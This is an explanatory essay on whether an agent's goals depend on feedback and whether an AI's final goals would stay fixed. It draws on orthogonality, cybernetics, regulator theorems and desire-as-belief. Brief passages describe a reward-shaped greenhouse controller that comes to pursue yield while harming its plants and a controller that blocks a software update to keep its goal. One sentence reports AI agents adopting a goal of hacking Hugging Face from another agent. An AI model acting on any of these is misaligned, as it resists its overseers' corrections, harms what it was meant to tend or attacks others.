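# Do Goals Require Feedback, and Would an AI's Objectives Stay Fixed Without It?

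## What does it mean to say that a goal needs feedback?

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring something about. People, companies and chess programs are agents, and arguably so are thermostats. An agent's goal is what it tries to bring about. Feedback is information about the results of an agent's actions that reaches the agent and affects what it does next, as when a driver sees the car drifting towards the edge of the road and turns the wheel a little.

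People who study advanced AI disagree about whether goals need feedback. Some think that an intelligent agent in a complex world must use feedback to work out what it wants and to keep revising the answer. The standard view in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, is that an agent could correct all its beliefs about the world and still want exactly what it originally wanted. If goals depend on feedback, a powerful system that starts with a bad goal might drop it through experience; otherwise, experience will only make the system better at pursuing that goal.

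### The claim and the usual reply

In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent has to learn what it wants by acting and seeing what happens. A complex world keeps producing situations that nobody had in mind when choosing the goal, and no agent can know beforehand what to want in all of them. If so, only a system that does not learn can have a permanently fixed goal. A thermostat is one example. Its set point, the temperature on the dial, stays where someone last left it, and the thermostat gets no information about whether 20 degrees was a sensible choice.

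Several writers have said something close to this, though they do not all mean the same thing by "goal". *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what human reasoning about causes can teach machine learning, describes agents that must adapt their goals on the fly. Someone looking for food stops once fed, and a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend now has the goal of fixing the bicycle. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) is more radical. It argues that the accepted definition of intelligence starts from an agent that already has a goal, and so leaves out how anything comes to have goals, which can happen gradually. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, held that human values have to be "revisable like our beliefs" if they are to be about anything, because what we care about depends on our understanding of the world, which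 can turn out to be wrong.

A commenter in *is value amendment a convergent instrumental goal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offered a more cautious version, suggesting that highly intelligent AIs with fixed final goals may not be feasible to build. If so, every practical AI above a certain level of intelligence would be confused about its goals, as people are, and would have to figure them out by something like philosophical reasoning.

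The usual reply is that learning changes an agent's beliefs and plans but not its final goal. The cyclist with the flat tyre still wants to see the friend. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) assumes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, and his argument about keeping goals applies only to final goals.

*why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a question nostalgebraist put to alignment researchers, describes the kind of AI they seem to have in mind. This AI has one final goal and many abilities, such as playing chess or guessing what people are thinking. Each ability may involve strenuously pursuing a lesser goal, like winning the game. The final goal is a wrapper around these abilities. It determines which of them the AI uses and when, and nothing that happens inside the wrapper can change it. nostalgebraist asks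 why anyone should expect AIs to work this way, given that people do not.

### A greenhouse and its controller

Suppose a computer program runs a greenhouse of a hundred tomato plants. It reads thermometers, moisture probes and cameras, and controls the heaters, vents, lamps and taps. The grower has told it to keep the plants healthy.

If the controller pursues the plants' health for its own sake, then health is its final goal. Watering the beds, holding the air at 22 degrees and reordering fertiliser are instrumental goals. The controller pursues them because they help keep the plants healthy, and it would drop any that stopped helping.

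The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes means that cause an end, such as flicking a switch to light a room, from means that are part of the end, such as playing one measure of a sonata. Watering a tomato plant causes it to be healthy, whereas having sound roots is part of being healthy. The controller can therefore lack information about what health is, as well as about what will produce it.

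"Keep the plants healthy" is a maintenance goal, one that is never finished. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* writes such goals as rules that say to adopt a smaller goal whenever a certain condition holds. For example, if the soil in bed 4 is dry, the rule produces the goal of getting water to bed 4. These smaller goals come and go all day, while the rule that produces them stays the same. The person who stops looking for food after dinner seems to fit the same pattern.

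A plain goal is either met or not, which is too crude for many purposes. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* contrasts the goal of getting Sam a coffee with the work of a doctor, who has to weigh suffering, life expectancy, cost and possible lawsuits against one another. A utility function handles such trade-offs by giving every possible outcome a number, and the agent's goal is then to make that number high. For the controller, the simplest utility function is the number of healthy plants, from 0 to 100. A more detailed one could determine whether ninety thriving plants and ten dead ones are better than a hundred mediocre ones.

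Belief updating means changing one's picture of the world in response to evidence. Its standard form is Bayes' rule. *The Essence of Intelligence* (Poole and Mackworth, 2026) illustrates the rule with diseases and symptoms. The probability of a disease given the symptoms equals the probability of the symptoms given the disease, times the prior probability of the disease, divided by the overall probability of the symptoms.

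It works for tomatoes too. Say the leaves are wilting, and the controller puts 80% on dry soil and 20% on root rot, which comes from too much water. Then a moisture probe reads "wet". Suppose a probe gives that reading 90% of the time when the roots are rotting, and 10% of the time in dry soil, because probes are sometimes faulty. Then

P(rot | wet) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

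Suppose the controller's utility function counts healthy plants. More watering would leave 100 if the soil is dry and 40 if the roots are rotting, while withholding water would leave 50 and 90 respectively. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each of these numbers by its probability and adds up the results for each action. Before the reading, watering scores 88 and withholding water scores 58. After it, watering scores about 58 and withholding water about 78, so the controller shuts the taps. This illustrates the usual reply, since the reading has changed the controller's beliefs and plan but not its utility function.

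This picture is neat partly because we chose to describe the controller's beliefs and its goal separately. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematical framework in which a system's states combine belief-like and desire-like features, and new information updates the combination. Every system fits some description of this kind, though the description is sometimes trivial. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that a real machine keeps its beliefs and goal separate, particularly if the machine was trained rather than built to a design.

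### What feedback can do for a goal

Feedback can inform an agent about the world, show it what its goal means in a particular case, or change the goal itself.

The moisture reading was feedback about the world. The controller had been watering, the water had pooled, and the controller received this information through the probe. *Feedback is central to agency* contrasts systems that work this way with a car whose builders know the exact route and hardcode every turn. The greenhouse equivalent of that car is a timer that opens the taps at six every morning, however wet the soil is. A controller that uses feedback about the world measures the results against its goal, but the results don't change the goal.

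Suppose next that the plants grow tall, dark green and leafy, and hardly flower. The controller has measured everything it can about them, but it still has to treat them as healthy or not, and the instruction doesn't settle which. The grower looks at them and marks them as unhealthy. This is feedback about what the goal means, because it gives the controller more information about what "healthy" covers.

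To see how feedback could change the goal itself, suppose the controller is a learning system and the owner adds a reward, a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. The reward rises with the weight of tomatoes sold. Over several seasons, it strengthens the habit of forcing the plants with long hours under the lamps and heavy feeding, which produces a huge early crop but kills the plants by August. Eventually weight replaces the controller's old final goal, and the controller pursues it for its own sake, even when it can foresee that the plants will suffer and even after the owner has switched off the reward. The reward was a signal that shaped the controller, not the goal itself, and what a system ends up pursuing after such shaping is a further question.

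A rough way to tell clarification from change is to judge the new behavior by the old goal. By the standard of plant health, the controller that used to pass leafy, flowerless plants as healthy has corrected a mistake, while the controller that forces its plants has got worse.

People's goals show the same difference. Bostrom points out that people want their beliefs about their own values to change as they get to know themselves better, and that sometimes they change the values too. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. *Circling some basic confusions*, a short personal working note, draws nearly the same distinctions between correcting one's facts, clarifying a concept one already cared about, and changing something at a basic level. It also includes a guess that changes in people's most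 basic values are very rare.

It can be hard to tell clarifying a goal from changing it. Darcey, a commenter on nostalgebraist's essay, imagined a machine that has to maximise the number of paperclips and has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It learns that people use paperclips to hold sheets of paper together, so it makes sure that people and paper continue to exist. If people start clipping thicker bundles, it makes bigger clips. If they start using the word "paperclip" for something else, it makes that instead. Whether its goal has then changed depends on whether the goal was originally stated as maximising paperclips or as maximising whatever people call paperclips. The same question would arise for a controller that takes the meaning of "healthy" from growers if they started calling a plant healthy whenever it sold well.

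### What it means for a goal to be stable

The word "stable" also has several meanings. In the weakest sense, a goal is stable if it happens not to change. For example, if nobody rewrites the controller's instruction between May and September, and no reward acts on it, the controller has the same goal in September as it had in May.

An agent can also act to keep its goal, which is called goal preservation or, in Bostrom's phrase, goal-content integrity. A controller that did this might block a software update that would make it maximise sales instead. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* argues that agents which choose actions by their expected results will normally behave this way, a claim that needs separate examination.

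The most demanding sense is that the goal survives the agent's learning and reflection. The controller would still have its original goal after learning all of botany, discovering that plants are very different from what it had believed, examining its own workings, and considering why it should care about tomatoes.

Whether a goal lasts is a different question from whether the agent protects it or whether it would survive new learning. A controller whose instruction is stored in read-only memory keeps the same goal without doing anything to protect it. Another controller might try hard to protect its goal and still lose it to a faulty disk. A goal may also last for years only because the agent has never learned anything that might change it.

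Alignment researchers have a related term, "reflectively stable". As *reflective stability* defines it, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. A "satisficer", an agent that accepts any plan with good enough expected results, fails this test. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also approve of building a maximiser, since that would do well enough too. The definition is about what agents choose, so it mostly concerns goal preservation and leaves out changes an agent doesn't choose, like the one the reward produced in the greenhouse. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) treats it as an open question whether an AI's alignment has to be reflectively stable before people can safely give it useful intellectual work.

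### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of fixed goals in AI nearly always bring in the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom, who named it, wrote that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom in choosing the ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. In the greenhouse, equally capable controllers could aim at healthy tomatoes, dead tomatoes or as many aphids as possible. The thesis covers only final goals, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that instrumental goals will often coincide. All of these controllers, for example, would have working sensors as an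 instrumental goal.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not whether they remain stable over time. In *General purpose intelligence*, a long defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong sets aside the idea that goals and intelligence vary freely "in any dynamical sense" and argues only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist. Bostrom also allows for dynamical constraints in minds that can modify themselves. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

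Stronger readings do touch on stability. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, gives a weak form, that somewhere among all possible designs there is an agent that pursues a given achievable goal, and a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-understanding. He adds that if agents with odd goals ran into special difficulty over how to make sure that they went on pursuing them, this would count against the thesis. The strong form therefore implies that some agents could keep an odd goal while thinking clearly about themselves. (The labels are not standard. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), "weak" means that a pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in some environment, and "strong" that it is possible in any.)

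Even Yudkowsky's strong form is about what can exist. *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers, including Armstrong in his paper, slide from saying that such agents are possible to wording that suggests they are likely. In the greenhouse example, someone can accept that a brilliant controller devoted to aphids is possible and still expect most controllers that people actually build to revise their goals after a year of feedback. Ruling that out requires a further argument about what agents do when they could change their goals, or about whether anything they learn could give them a reason to.

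## Can an agent reach a goal in a changing world without feedback?

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s, partly around the idea that feedback explains purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to bring purpose back into science. They thought scientists had given it up because it seemed to involve a later event causing an earlier one, as if hitting a target caused a torpedo to turn. But a torpedo can steer by its present error, the gap between its current state and the state of hitting the target, and this error exists before the torpedo hits.

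### Purpose as error correction

On their account, behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. This includes the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo but not that of a clock, which was designed for a purpose but doesn't work towards a final condition. Feedback is negative when it reduces the error, as when a torpedo that has veered left receives a signal that turns it right. Positive feedback amplifies what is already happening, as in some electrical amplifiers.

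The paper's strongest claim is "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." Its reason is that reaching a goal takes signals from the goal "at some time". That qualification matters because the paper goes on to describe purposeful behaviour with no feedback during the act. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the strike, so it has to know beforehand whatever it needs to know about the frog's position. Another example is a machine set to hit a light that it can't detect. Presumably whoever aimed the machine could see the light. The argument supports the claim that information about the goal has to enter the process at some point, but not that the agent needs feedback throughout. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early cybernetics paper, leaves out the qualification and reports the conclusion that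 negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour.

The philosopher Richard Taylor noted in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 paper counts any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor had emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper, including their test for distinguishing purposeful from non-purposeful behaviour.

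That test does look too generous. If it's enough that we can interpret something as directed towards a final condition, then a rock in a stream might have the purpose of staying where it is. Requiring negative feedback rules out the rock, but someone who goes to the fridge for milk has a purpose even if there is no milk there to send signals. The natural reply is that the person has an idea of what they want and compares what they see with it. But then feedback explains how people pursue a goal they already have, not how they came to have it.

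### The greenhouse with and without feedback

A numerical example shows the case for feedback. Suppose the greenhouse controller's set point is 22 degrees, and the heater runs on a schedule that would hold exactly 22 if nothing unexpected happened. Every hour, clouds, wind and open doors shift the temperature by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. For simplicity, assume each shift lasts until something undoes it.

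Without feedback, the shifts accumulate. The variance of a sum of independent shifts is the sum of their variances, so after 100 hours the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10 degrees. The greenhouse could easily be at 12 or 32 degrees.

Now give the controller a thermometer and have it correct half of the error every hour. Each hour's error is then half the previous one plus a new shift:

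new error = ½ × old error + new shift

Halving an error divides its variance by four, so once the variance V settles, it satisfies V = V/4 + 1. This gives V = 4/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.15 degrees, which is the same after 100 hours as after 10,000.

The set point was 22 degrees in both cases. Feedback only made the controller far better at holding the greenhouse there.

More correction isn't always better. A controller that corrects by twice the error turns an error of 3 degrees too warm into one of 3 degrees too cold, and after 100 hours it does as badly as a controller with no feedback. If it corrects by more than twice the error, the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-chasing machine that fails this way, and compared it to patients with cerebellar damage, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

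An agent can also do without feedback if it responds to a disturbance before an error occurs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, called error correction a "primitive and demonstrably inferior" method, because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its brain has a centre that produces more heat when the blood cools, but the nerves in the skin detect the cold first, so the temperature in the brain rises without having fallen. In the greenhouse, a sensor on the roof could let the controller turn up the heating as soon as the wind picks up. This isn't feedback, because the sensor measures the weather, not the results of the controller's actions.

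An agent can, in principle, reach a goal in a changing world without feedback if it detects every disturbance and knows exactly how to cancel it. In practice, it will miss a little. If the roof sensor lets the controller cancel 90% of every shift, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees an hour. The standard deviation of the accumulated error is 1 degree after 100 hours, but 10 degrees after 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months. Anticipation makes feedback less urgent, but the controller still needs a thermometer to correct the errors its predictions leave.

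### How many responses a controller needs

Information doesn't help a controller that has too few ways to act on it. Suppose the sun can warm the greenhouse by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, and the controller can only leave the vent shut or open it to cool the air by 4 degrees.

| Warming by the sun | Temperature, vent shut | Temperature, vent open | Result of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
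| 0 | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| 1 | 23 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 | 25 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| 5 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 6 | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 29 | 25 | 25 |

Even a controller that knows exactly how much the sun will warm the greenhouse ends up with four different temperatures. It can't get fewer, because each temperature appears at most once in each of the two columns. One temperature can therefore cover at most two of the eight rows, so covering all eight takes at least 8/2 = 4 temperatures.

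The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he called the general result the law of requisite variety, and the Cybernetics Society quotes his slogan for it, "only variety can destroy variety". According to *Ashby Ch 11*, an online summary of his chapter, the variety of the outcomes, measured as a logarithm, is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In the greenhouse, the minimum is 3 bits minus 1 bit, which is 2 bits, or four outcomes.

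The law assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, which is often false. A greenhouse with thick walls might heat up by the same amount in weak or moderate sun, before the controller acts. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes this point about buffering in general, and adds the example of a bacterium that copes with a fairly complex environment by doing only two things, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

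The law also covers only the number of outcomes, not which ones are acceptable. Whether the controller has enough responses therefore depends on what someone wants from the greenhouse. If tomatoes do well anywhere between 20 and 25 degrees, a vent with two positions is good enough.

### Whether a controller needs a model

Conant and Ashby claimed that a good controller has to be a model of whatever it controls. In their good regulator theorem, the best regulators (their word for controllers) are those that make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become harder to predict.

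In their proof, Conant and Ashby suppose that one of the best regulators sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Say it opens the greenhouse vent on some hot, dry afternoons but not on others, and the temperature ends up at 22 degrees with the vent open and 25 with it closed. If it always chose the option leading to whichever temperature was already more common overall, the outcomes would become more uniform and the entropy would fall, so it can't have been one of the best regulators. The best ones may still vary their responses in ways that don't affect the outcome, but this adds needless complexity, and the simplest of them always respond to the same state in the same way. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

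That is a very thin sense of "model", since a regulator that did the same thing in every state would pass. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth points out that the proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, so it doesn't have to work anything out. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Entropy is also a strange measure of success in reaching a goal, since a greenhouse that is always at exactly 5 degrees has zero entropy even if the cold kills the tomatoes.

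Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator would need an internal model. It has to make the best possible decisions, and its information has to arrive in stages, so that it must store some of what it receives early on. There has to be a penalty for storing information, so that it keeps no more than it needs. The later information also has to determine which of many different tasks it must perform. For example, the controller might take its readings in the morning but not receive the grower's instruction to save water, speed up the crop or prepare for a storm until the afternoon. If the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the readings imply about the greenhouse could matter, the controller has to store exactly the probabilities that those readings justify.

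In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also start from an agent that has to handle many tasks. The agent receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance possible, where δ is its failure rate. The agent's world has a finite number of states, all visible to it and reachable from one another, and the world's probabilities never change.

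Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only which actions the agent takes for which goals can reconstruct how this world works. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate of P is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an ideal agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, that's about 0.07. For an agent that guarantees only half the best possible chance of success, it's 0.1. So even a fairly unreliable agent needs a good model if it can handle long enough goals.

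The method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it chooses. Suppose the greenhouse controller meets its goal if it presses a red button and the vent then cools the air on at most 60 of 100 tries, or if it presses a blue button and the vent then cools the air on more than 60. A competent controller presses the button for the likelier option, so its choice is evidence of how often the vent works. Repeating the test with different numbers in place of 60 narrows the estimate.

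In an experiment in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that the proof works with simpler goals.

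The theorem doesn't cover every agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model of this kind if it only has to be good at goals it can reach with its next action. When the theorem does apply, it shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

This result is much better evidence than the good regulator theorem that capable agents have to know about their world. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents will have to do some of their learning as they act if nobody can work out the world's dynamics in advance, which gives feedback a role. But their agent receives its goal as an input, and it would use the same knowledge whether someone asked it for healthy tomatoes or dead ones.

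### When feedback moves the set point

In all of these cases, someone set the goal and it stayed fixed. People working in this tradition also described systems in which feedback changes the set points. These systems look more like agents that work out their goals as they go.

In *The Things We Do*, a driver sets her cruise control at 65 miles an hour, and that speed becomes the system's goal. If it starts to rain, she might lower it to 50 because she wants to arrive safely. William T. Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour called perceptual control theory, thought that people contain many such arrangements. His *Living Control Systems* (1989) describes control systems that compare what they perceive with a reference signal, equivalent to a set point, from a higher system. Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* uses this hierarchy of negative feedback systems to explain what we ordinarily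 call people's purposes.

A greenhouse could work like this too. One loop might keep the air at its set point, while another measured how fast the plants were growing and raised that set point from 22 to 24 degrees when growth was slow. The temperature target would then change often, as instrumental goals do. The hierarchy can't go up forever, so the highest loop has to get its reference from something else, such as the grower or, in animals, evolution. That reference could also change, but the hierarchy wouldn't explain why.

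In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby described what he called an ultrastable system. It has an ordinary feedback loop and a second, slower one that monitors a few vital quantities, such as an animal's body temperature. If one of these leaves the range in which the animal can survive, the slower loop keeps changing how the ordinary loop works, more or less at random, until the vital quantities are back in range.

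For example, whenever more than ten plants are wilting, the greenhouse controller might try random settings for heat and water until one brings the number back down, and then keep that setting. If one setting in twenty works, this takes twenty tries on average, and it doesn't require any information about why the plants were wilting. The limit of ten wilting plants would stay the same through a bad summer, though somebody who saw the settings change repeatedly might think the controller's goal was changing.

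The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who applied cybernetics to governments, went furthest with his idea of goal-changing feedback, which rearranges whatever inside a system gave it its old goal, so that it starts to pursue a different one. In *Political Self-Awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, he also distinguishes messages about events outside a system from messages about the system's own messages. A ministry might receive reports on crime, and also reports on how it has handled those reports. A system with both kinds of message could find that it had missed a target five years running, and change the target.

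This idea doesn't require a higher standard that stays fixed, and without one the results can be bad. Suppose the greenhouse heater is faulty and the air never gets above 16 degrees. Each week, the controller moves its target halfway to the temperature it reached, from 22 to 19, then to 17.5, then to 16.75. After two months there is almost no error left, but the plants are as cold as they were at the start. The rule for changing the target stayed the same throughout, but it isn't a goal, because the controller doesn't look for other ways to satisfy it and wouldn't try to stop someone from deleting it.

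If we say that the controller's real goal was always to have a small error, then it achieved that goal perfectly, but the goal had nothing to do with tomatoes. To call the new target an improvement, we need some standard other than the gap between target and result. In Ashby's system, that standard is the range of the vital quantities, and in Powers's hierarchy it is the reference one level up. The mathematics of control doesn't cover whether experience could ever show that the highest standard was mistaken.

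The cybernetic arguments therefore give little support to the strong claim that only systems that don't learn can have permanently fixed goals. A controller can learn from every reading and still keep its original set point. The mathematics also takes the goal as given. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if a system keeps itself or its surroundings within a "good set" of states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial. The observer also chooses the good set. For a thermostat, one observer might choose every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees, while another could choose a different range and so attribute a different goal to the same thermostat. We can prove that a machine will keep a greenhouse between 19 and 25 degrees without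 knowing whether it wants to, or what it would do if it could choose the range.

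## Can experience correct a final goal, or only the beliefs that serve it?

If the greenhouse controller could choose its own temperature range, it would need a way to tell a good range from a bad one. It can learn from its readings how warm the air is and what the heater does. Many philosophers doubt that such information could ever show that a final goal was mistaken, because they think goals aren't true or false in the way beliefs are.

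### Direction of fit

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a long tradition in treating a belief as a picture of how the world is, and a desire as a picture of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. A desire in this sense doesn't have to involve feeling, so the controller's final goal counts as one.

A belief and a desire can be about the same thing. The controller might believe that bed 4 is moist, or it might want it to be. If the bed is dry, the belief is wrong and the controller should change it. The desire isn't wrong, only unsatisfied, and the controller should turn on the tap. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a mismatch is fixed by changing the belief in the first case and the world in the second.

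Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, use this difference to argue that an AI can't acquire wholly new desires by itself. They think learning requires some kind of reinforcement, and they write, "The world can reinforce my beliefs, but not my desires." Someone who believes it's raining can check by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can confirm a wish for rain. New desires therefore have to come from desires the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

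They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. Their example of an unproductive desire comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman game-playing program. They think AlphaZero wants to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. That desire can produce one to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not one to make paperclips. They say it isn't even a desire to win chess matches, because if it were, AlphaZero would try to persuade people to play against it. Since no desire can produce one more productive than itself, a specialised AI will stay specialised however intelligent it becomes.

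This seems right about AlphaZero in the middle of a game, but less convincing about systems whose desires come from training. Jebari and Lundborg hold that a machine has a desire if attributing the desire to it helps us predict what it will do. Suppose that in May we can predict what the greenhouse controller will do by assuming it wants healthy plants. After a summer of rewards for the weight of tomatoes sold, we can predict what it will do only by assuming it wants to increase that weight. By their own test it has a new desire, which it didn't derive from the old one.

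They would presumably reply that reward is an outside influence. They say the same about natural selection, which they describe as a kind of programmer that gave animals productive desires over billions of years. They also argue that training signals are much narrower than animal pain. An AI that loses points for losing at chess learns only about chess and would need new loss functions (the formulas that score its errors) to learn Tetris, whereas an animal in pain learns to avoid many things that resemble the cause.

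If so, how broad a system's desires become depends on how broad its training is. A developer who rewards one system for success at thousands of different tasks might give it a broad desire that nobody wrote down. The outside influence could also be another machine. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent rather than a human. The goal was new to them, though it may only have been a means to something else.

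Experience can change what an agent wants without giving the agent a reason for the change. The argument from direction of fit is therefore stronger as an argument that experience can't correct a final goal than as an argument that it can't change one. Seeing that it's dry outside gives someone a reason to stop believing that it's raining, but it doesn't seem to give them a reason to stop wanting rain, unless they wanted the rain for some further purpose.

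### Hume's dilemma

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) gives a more general version of the problem in *Superintelligence as superethical*. An agent can easily learn instrumental goals, because it can check whether they serve its final goal.

Now suppose the controller replaces its goal of plant health with feeding as many people as possible. If it had a reason, such as seeing that healthy plants fed very few people, then feeding people seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the controller learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. It supports David Hume's thesis that beliefs, even ethical ones, can't influence goals unless the agent already has some other goal, such as being ethical.

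Petersen doesn't think this settles the matter, because people do seem to learn new final goals. When Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than money, we think his fundamental values have changed and that he is better for it. We could say that he always wanted happiness and only found a better way to get it, but a goal that vague hardly guides anyone, and Aristotle already complained that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude. Petersen proposes that an agent can fill in a vague final goal by making its goals and beliefs more coherent.

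Even without that answer, the dilemma allows a goal to change according to a standard that the agent doesn't pursue, as when the controller with the faulty heater kept lowering its target. The standard can also belong to someone else, such as a grower who has excellent reasons for resetting the controller. But the dilemma makes it hard to understand how an agent could discover, by its own standards, that its most basic standard was wrong.

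### Whether desires could follow beliefs about what is good

Experience could correct an agent's final goals if its desires depended on its beliefs about what is good, because evidence could correct those beliefs like any others.

David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) defends Hume against an opponent who thinks our beliefs about what is good can override our desires. In the example, a philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, so a belief seems to have defeated a desire. Lewis answers that some desires are warm, like wanting a friend for a colleague, and others are cold, like wanting to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move us too.

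Lewis also argued that desires can't follow beliefs in this way if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. His opponent's idea, in its simplest form, is that a rational agent wants A exactly as much as it thinks A likely to be good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is the strength of the desire, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set out the simplest of his arguments, from a sequel he published in 1996. It also assumes Invariance, which says that finding out that A is true doesn't change how much the agent wants A. The strength of the desire is P(A is good) before the agent finds out and P(A is good, given A) afterwards. Invariance says that these are equal, so A and "A is good" have to be independent and stay independent whatever the agent learns.

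They won't. Suppose the controller thinks there is a 50% chance that the crop will come early and, independently, a 50% chance that an early crop would be good. Then the grower leaves a message saying that at least one of these is true.

| Possibility | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Early crop, and early is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Early crop, and early isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
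| Late crop, and early is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Late crop, and early isn't good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that an early crop is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but its probability conditional on the crop being early is still (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The controller now wants an early crop to degree 2/3, but would want it only to degree 1/2 if it learned that the crop was early, which breaks Invariance. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) use a message that widens the gap, namely that "an early crop is good" and "the crop is early" aren't both true. The probability that an early crop is good then falls to 1/3, and conditional on an early crop it falls to 0. Lewis concluded that we should keep Bayes' rule and reject the link between desire and belief.

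Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, escapes the argument by changing the link. On his version, the agent wants A to the degree that it thinks A would be good given that A is true. In the table, that is 1/2 both before and after the message. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis thought Price's version was equivalent to saying that there is one objectively good thing, G, and that every rational agent wants A to the degree that A makes G likely:

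V(A) = P(G, given A)

This would mean that all rational agents ultimately want the same thing, a much stronger claim than Lewis's opponent set out to defend. Campbell replies that each agent could have its own G. He also thinks the original argument fails because it treats A and "A is good" as logically independent. He derives from the link that the probability of "A is good" must equal the probability of a good outcome given A. Learning A can't change that probability, because it already takes A as given.

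Campbell's reply may make the mathematics work, but it leaves the agent with what looks very much like a fixed final goal. Evidence can change the controller's estimate of whether an early crop makes G more likely, but the formula includes no way for evidence to change G itself.

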